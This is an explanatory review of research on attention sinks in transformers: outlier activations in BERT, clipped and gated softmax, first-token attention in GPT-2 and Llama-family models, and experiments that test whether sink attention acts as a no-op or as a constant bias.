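| −0.01 | 1.0% | 198 | 7.06 |
| −0.015 | 1.5% | 39 | 4.54 |
| −0.025 | 2.4% | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| −0.04 | 3.8% | 20 | 4.65 |

A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each one 0.8%. The weakest setting puts the cut-off below that, so a head cannot output zero by spreading its attention evenly, and the outliers remain large. They shrink most between cut-offs of 1.0% and 1.5%, where a roughly even spread starts to fall entirely below the cut-off. This suggests that many heads in the clipped models output zero by spreading their attention, as the more diffuse attention maps also indicate. The best cut-off also falls as texts get longer, which fits this explanation. In a six-layer BERT trained on texts of 32 to 256 tokens, the best values of γ were between −2 and −4 divided by the length, which puts the cut-off at roughly two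 to four times an even share.

#### How much of the difference to believe

The standard model doesn't have to do as badly as it did at 8 bits, where its perplexity was 1,294 with a standard deviation of 1,046 across runs. With 6-bit parameters and a better method for choosing their range, its perplexity was only 6.49, because that method also happens to reduce the activations. The modified models still did better, at 4.56 with clipping and 4.71 with gates.

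The gains before quantization are small. For most gate designs, perplexity was 4.48 or 4.49, about the same as for the standard model, and Bondarenko and colleagues warn that the improvement may not carry over to other settings. The gate in the results table is also the best of seven designs. With the simplest gates, the largest activation was between 71 and 178, far below the standard model's 735 but well above the best gate's 39.2. The best gate has a hidden layer, which raised the training time from 92.8 to 119.1 hours.

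Bondarenko and colleagues' experiments on an image model show that outliers can have other causes. Adding one layer normalization at the model's input reduced its largest activation from 359 to 81 with standard softmax. The paper's summary table exaggerates the benefit of clipping and gating for this model, because the clipped and gated models have the extra normalization and the standard model does not. Both methods also reduced the outliers without it, and the BERT comparison does not have this mismatch. Clipping did not help a small text-generating model, and the researchers do not know why.

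### Does attention to [SEP] fall?

It is not known whether attention to [SEP] falls in these BERT models, because Bondarenko and colleagues do not report the share that [SEP] receives, with or without a gate. They show attention maps for example texts, describe the softmax weights in the gated model as "significantly different", and say that both modified models can still represent a partial no-op. One can't compare a particular head before and after the change either, because the heads that show such patterns differ from one training run to the next.

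Smaller outliers do not guarantee less attention to the marker. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that Qiu and colleagues cut a language model's attention to its first token from 46.7% to 4.8% by giving each head its own gate. They found that a gate shared by all heads reduced the outliers but left 30.1% of attention on the first token. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also finds strong attention sinks in language models without large outliers.

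Some attention to [SEP] would probably remain in a gated BERT, because the gate is computed only from the attending token's vector, while whether a head has anything to do can depend on the rest of the text. For example, head 8-10 links direct objects to their verbs. Its gate might respond to nouns, but it could not depend on whether the sentence has a verb that takes the noun as its object unless earlier layers had already added this information to the noun's vector. Without that information, attention to [SEP] would still be useful.

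The other reason is that the attention weights have little effect on the output when the gate is nearly closed. If the gate is at 0.7%, the output will be tiny whether the head puts 90% of its weight on [SEP] or on a noun, so training does little to move the weight away from [SEP]. A measurement would therefore have to multiply the attention weights by the gate.

*Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers* (2025) instead computes the gate from the value vectors, so it can close on the token that receives the attention and cancel that token's contribution. The paper also describes a loop in which heavy attention to a token makes training shrink its value vector, which in turn makes the token a safer target for heads with nothing to add. A small initial difference is enough to start this loop, so neither the short value vectors nor the heavy attention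 had to come first.

### What would count against the no-op reading

The results are consistent with a no-op. The outliers did not stay near 735 when the heads had a gate, and predictions did not become much worse when clipping removed small weights. Outliers that stayed near 735 would have had some other cause, and much worse predictions would have meant that the small weights carried useful information.

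Bondarenko and colleagues show gate values only for examples, which leaves other possible results unmeasured. If heads in the gated model kept their gates open and still took long transformed vectors from [SEP], then [SEP] would be supplying information. If the gates stayed close to 1 for every token, that would suggest that heads rarely need to do nothing.

A more direct test would remove [SEP] before the softmax step in both a standard and a gated BERT. If attention to [SEP] only reduces a head's output, removing [SEP] should harm the standard model much more, because the gated model has another way to keep its outputs small. If [SEP] supplies information that heads use, both models should get worse.

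*BERT Busters* offers indirect evidence that BERT can replace most of what the outliers store. Disabling outliers 308 and 381 after fine-tuning lowered the score by up to 44 points on a GLUE task. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled them before fine-tuning, the largest loss was 2.9 points. BERT evidently learns another way to do the same job during fine-tuning, though the experiment does not show which.

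The main rival explanation is the uneven frequency of words. Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting point and measured how much accuracy on MNLI depended on the worst outlier:

| Training text | Accuracy | Accuracy without the worst outlier |
|---|---|---|
| [SEP] after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| [SEP] only after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
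| [SEP] after every sentence, half of the frequent ordinary tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Making the word frequencies more even nearly eliminated the dependence on outliers, although all three models used the same softmax. Making [SEP] about ten times rarer did not reduce it. Puccetti and colleagues conclude that the outliers come from the skewed frequencies in the training text, not from the Transformer design itself. They acknowledge that the third model is weaker overall, which may account for part of the difference.

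Bondarenko and colleagues removed most of the outliers by changing the attention formula while keeping the training text the same, which counts against a purely frequency-based explanation. The two findings are compatible if outliers require both softmax, which makes a head put its surplus weight somewhere, and skewed token frequencies, which provide common tokens that are easy to recognize and carry little information. Training gated and ungated models on both the normal and the altered text would test this. If outliers do require both, large ones should appear only in the ungated model trained on normal text.

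## GPT-2 and later language models: does the most-attended token contribute little?

In models that write text from left to right, such as GPT-2 and Llama, many heads put most of their attention weight on the first token, the only one that every position can attend to. Its transformed vector could be short, like that of [SEP] in BERT, so that it contributes little. It could also be substantial and add the same content every time.

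### Null attention in GPT-2

In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) ran GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads like BERT-base, on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token, and in some heads the share was more than 97%.

Part of this is unavoidable in short texts, because the first token can attend only to itself and the second only to itself and the first. If every token spread its attention evenly over the tokens it can see, the first token of a 28-token sentence, about the average length in the data, would receive 14% of the attention, a quarter of the observed share.

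Vig and Belinkov's explanation resembles the one Clark and colleagues gave for BERT in the same year. Tokens seemed to attend to the first token by default when nothing elsewhere was relevant. Vig and Belinkov called this "null attention" and excluded it from their analysis. They did not measure the transformed vectors, so the idea that this attention does nothing was an assumption.

They excluded attention to the first token differently in two measurements. To measure how widely a head spreads its attention, they rescaled the remaining weights but skipped any token that gave the first token more than 90% of its attention, since rescaling would have magnified its other, very small weights. To measure which kinds of word a head's attention comes from, they did not rescale, so a word that attends almost entirely to the first token counts for little. The result therefore reflects which words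 a head is active for. For example, the ten heads with the largest share of attention from punctuation are all in the last six layers.

In GPT-2, the first token receives the most attention because of its position. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured the attention weight that tokens in the second half of 40-token texts place on the first token. It averages 0.563 over layers 4 to 11. Setting the first token's word vector to zero barely changes this average (0.561), but replacing the first position vector with the second reduces it to 0.017.

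In other models, attention depends on both the token and its position. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) tested three models whose texts begin with a start marker, and swapped that marker with the 16th token. The marker still drew heavy attention in its new place, and so did the ordinary token that now came first.

### The name "attention sink"

The later name, "attention sink", comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* by Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), who wanted chatbots to handle very long conversations. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and the obvious way to save memory is to drop the oldest. In a test of Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book, keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens gave a perplexity of 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 gave 5.40, and replacing those first four with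 line breaks gave 5.60.

The content of the first tokens evidently matters little. Dropping them removes their vectors, but it also raises the weights on all the other tokens, as removing [SEP] did in the three-token example. The weights would rise even if the first tokens' transformed vectors had length zero, so the collapse does not show that those vectors matter.

A second experiment comes closer to testing what the first token adds. Xiao and colleagues trained three models with 160 million parameters. One had a modified softmax, equivalent to including an extra token whose key and value are all zeros, so its heads could put weight there without adding anything. Its predictions still depended on the first tokens, and its perplexity on one book was 29,214 without them, 19.90 with one and 18.01 with four.

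The heads may need the first token to contribute something other than zero, or the extra token may have been hard to use. Its score is always 0, so to give it 99% of the weight among 1,024 other tokens, a head has to lower each of their scores to about −11.5. A head can raise the score of a learnable marker, and a model trained with one at the start of every text needed only that marker to reach a perplexity of 18.01.

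Xiao and colleagues also plotted BERT's attention for one sentence, saw large weights on [SEP] in most layers, and regarded this as the same phenomenon. Their 2023 paper does not cite Clark and colleagues, but MIT HAN Lab's 2025 retrospective on the project, *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, credits them with the earlier finding in BERT and the no-op explanation.

There are several competing theories of why sinks form. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* lists the softmax no-op, circuits built on outlier activations, and an implicit bias (a constant that the model adds to every token). Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks limit how far information mixes between tokens, while Ruscio and colleagues argue that they provide fixed reference points.

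### A short vector with a large weight

The first token's value vector is short in most models that researchers have measured. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compared its length with that of a typical value vector in the same head and found median ratios between 0.05 and 0.30. The paper describes this as 3 to 10 times shorter, but a ratio of 0.05 means 20 times shorter.

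Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, found that the first token's value vector has almost zero length in several models with ordinary softmax. They report that setting this vector to zero barely reduces performance. They conclude that the attention weight on the first token scales down the rest of the head's output, like the gates that Bondarenko and colleagues built into BERT.

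Their comparison with GPT-OSS, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, supports the no-op reading. Each of its heads has a learned number that takes part in the softmax but has no value vector, so weight on it adds exactly zero to the head's output. Many heads put most of their weight on this number.

But a short vector with a large weight can still make up much of a head's output, as in the earlier example with 100 ordinary tokens and two [SEP] tokens. The first token's vector also isn't short in every head. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate the output at many positions.

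### Finding heads that do nothing

If attention to the first token is a no-op, heads that attend to it heavily should be idle, and switching them off should do no harm. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested this on 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. They compared 12 tests for idle heads, including one based on the average weight on the first token and another based on the average length of the head's output relative to the other heads in its layer.

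For each input, they zeroed the outputs of the heads that a test labelled idle and measured accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The table gives the share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

| Model | Heads chosen by weight on the first token | Heads chosen by the best other test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
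| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

Output length relative to the layer was the best test for 8 of the 14 models. The last column has an advantage because it uses the best of 11 tests for each model. But the gap is also large on two other benchmarks, where the averages are 10.01% against 21.38% and 6.90% against 14.45%.

The weight on the first token often fails to identify idle heads because they put their surplus weight on a different token. OLMo-2 models divide it between two tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token of the text. Text length matters too, as it did for BERT on Java code. To label 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct as idle, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.265 on one benchmark but only 0.077 on MMLU, where the inputs have about 3,000 tokens. A head that gives the first token only 8% of its weight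 is not attending mainly to that token. The thresholds for the length of a head's output vector stayed between 0.435 and 0.473 on all three benchmarks.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which does use the first token, attention weight and output length still pick out mostly different heads. When each test selected about 10% of the heads, fewer than 19% of those selected by any test based on vectors or outputs were also among the heads with the most attention weight on the first token. The overlap expected by chance is about 10%.

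This is weaker evidence against the no-op explanation than it looks. Each test covers only the most extreme heads, so many others could have a fairly large weight and a fairly small output. A head can also produce little for other reasons, such as having only short value vectors. A head with a weight of 0.9 on the first token can still add a good deal from the other 0.1.

Whether a head is idle also depends on the text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which the effect of zeroing a head in Llama-2-7B could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. One would expect this of a head like BERT's 8-10, which has a function only for some words.

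### Adding nothing and adding the same vector

The length of a head's output vector does not show whether the head responds to the text or adds the same long vector at every position. Zeroing either kind of head may hurt the model, but the second kind passes on no information about the text.

The constant-vector idea predates the 2026 work. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) split the output of attention into the part from the heavily attended tokens, such as the first token and the first full stop, and the part from all other tokens. The first part was nearly identical at every position, so the paper describes it as an implicit version of the explicit bias terms in many networks, which are learned constants added to a layer's output. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) gives the same interpretation for models that handle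 several kinds of input.

The formula for the three-token example is (1 − *w*)*m* + *ws*. Under the no-op reading, *s* is close to zero. Under the constant-vector reading, *ws* is not negligible but hardly changes from one position to the next. Two interventions can distinguish these readings. One deletes the vector that the first token adds, and the other replaces it with its average over many texts and positions. Both leave the attention weights unchanged, so the other tokens keep their contributions.

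| What the first token adds | Effect of deleting it | Effect of replacing it with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | Little change | Little change |
| The same vector every time | Worse predictions | Little change |
| A vector that depends on the text or position | Worse predictions | Worse predictions |

### Replacing the first token's vector with its average

Ohashi (大橋), 木谷 and colleagues (2026) ran both interventions in *注意機構における Attention Sink のバイアス項的解釈* (roughly, "Interpreting attention sinks as bias terms"). They presented the paper, which was not peer-reviewed, at a Japanese language-processing conference in March 2026. They hypothesize that the first token adds a large constant.

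They first measured what the token adds in five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 web texts of 512 tokens each. For each layer, they added up the first token's weighted vectors over all heads. In most layers, the sum is 0.2 to 0.5 times as long as the combined vector from all the other tokens, which is a lot for one token out of 512.

They then measured how much this vector *u* varies around its average μ:

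$$R = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|u-\mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|u\|^2}$$

*R* is 0 for a constant vector and close to 1 for one whose average is negligible compared with its variation. It was between 0.01 and 0.1 for the first token and about 1 for other tokens.

Some of this constancy follows from the design of the models. A start marker at the beginning of every text can attend only to itself, so its vector in each layer is the same for every text. Each head's transformed version of that vector is therefore also the same, and only the attention weight on it can vary. The low value of *R* mainly shows that these weights are steady.

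A head that gives the first token a steady weight can still act as a no-op at some positions, by switching the rest of its output on and off. If a head gives the first token a weight of 0.98 at half of the positions and 0.80 at the other half, *R* is 0.01, so the token's vector counts as nearly constant. But the weight left for the other tokens changes tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20.

大橋 and colleagues ran the interventions on 100 other web texts. The table gives the increase in perplexity when they changed all layers at once and when they changed only the middle 40%.

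| Model | Original perplexity | Average, all layers | Deletion, all layers | Average, middle layers | Deletion, middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 6.94 | +0.16 | +2.38 | 0.00 | +0.56 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.00 | +0.28 | +1.75 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.44 | +7.31 | +4.94 | 0.00 | +0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.25 | +2.31 | +1.31 | +0.19 | +0.56 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 11.81 | +6.81 | +58.19 | +1.38 | +93.19 |

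The results for Mistral and Llama-2 fit the constant-vector reading. Deleting the first token's vector raises perplexity by 34% in Mistral and 25% in Llama-2, while replacing it with its average reverses nearly all of the increase. The harm from deletion agrees with Cunningham and Muça Cirone, who found that Llama-3.1's predictions got steadily worse as they shrank the same vector. It is harder to reconcile with the negligible loss that Fu and colleagues report, unless the loss depends heavily on the model or on how performance is measured.

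The other three models do not fit this pattern when all layers are changed at once. In both Qwen models, adding the average does more harm than adding nothing. 大橋 and colleagues suggest that models with explicit bias terms leave the constant part to those terms and use the first token for something that varies. Pythia and Qwen2.5 have such terms but Qwen3 does not, and 大橋 and colleagues acknowledge that the Qwen results need another explanation.

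The start marker may explain why the models differ. The standard software for Llama-2 and Mistral puts a marker in front of every text, but the software for Qwen and Pythia does not by default. 大橋 and colleagues say that they study sinks at the start marker, but not whether they added one for the three Qwen and Pythia models. If they did not, the first token was an ordinary word that differed from text to text, and an average over texts would be a poor substitute for it. The damage should then be greatest in the early layers, where the token's vector still depends heavily on the word. In Qwen3, using the average in the first 30% of the layers raises perplexity by 6.19 points, while using it in the middle or last layers does not raise it. In the middle layers, the average does less harm than deletion in all five models.

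The deletion figures may also overstate how much the constant matters. As defined in the paper, the interventions apply at every position, including the first, where the token attends only to itself. Deleting its vector there removes the attention layer's whole output at that position. This changes the token that all later positions attend to, and therefore their attention weights in later layers. Some of the loss may come from this change instead of from the missing constant. Intervening only from the second position onwards would separate the two effects.
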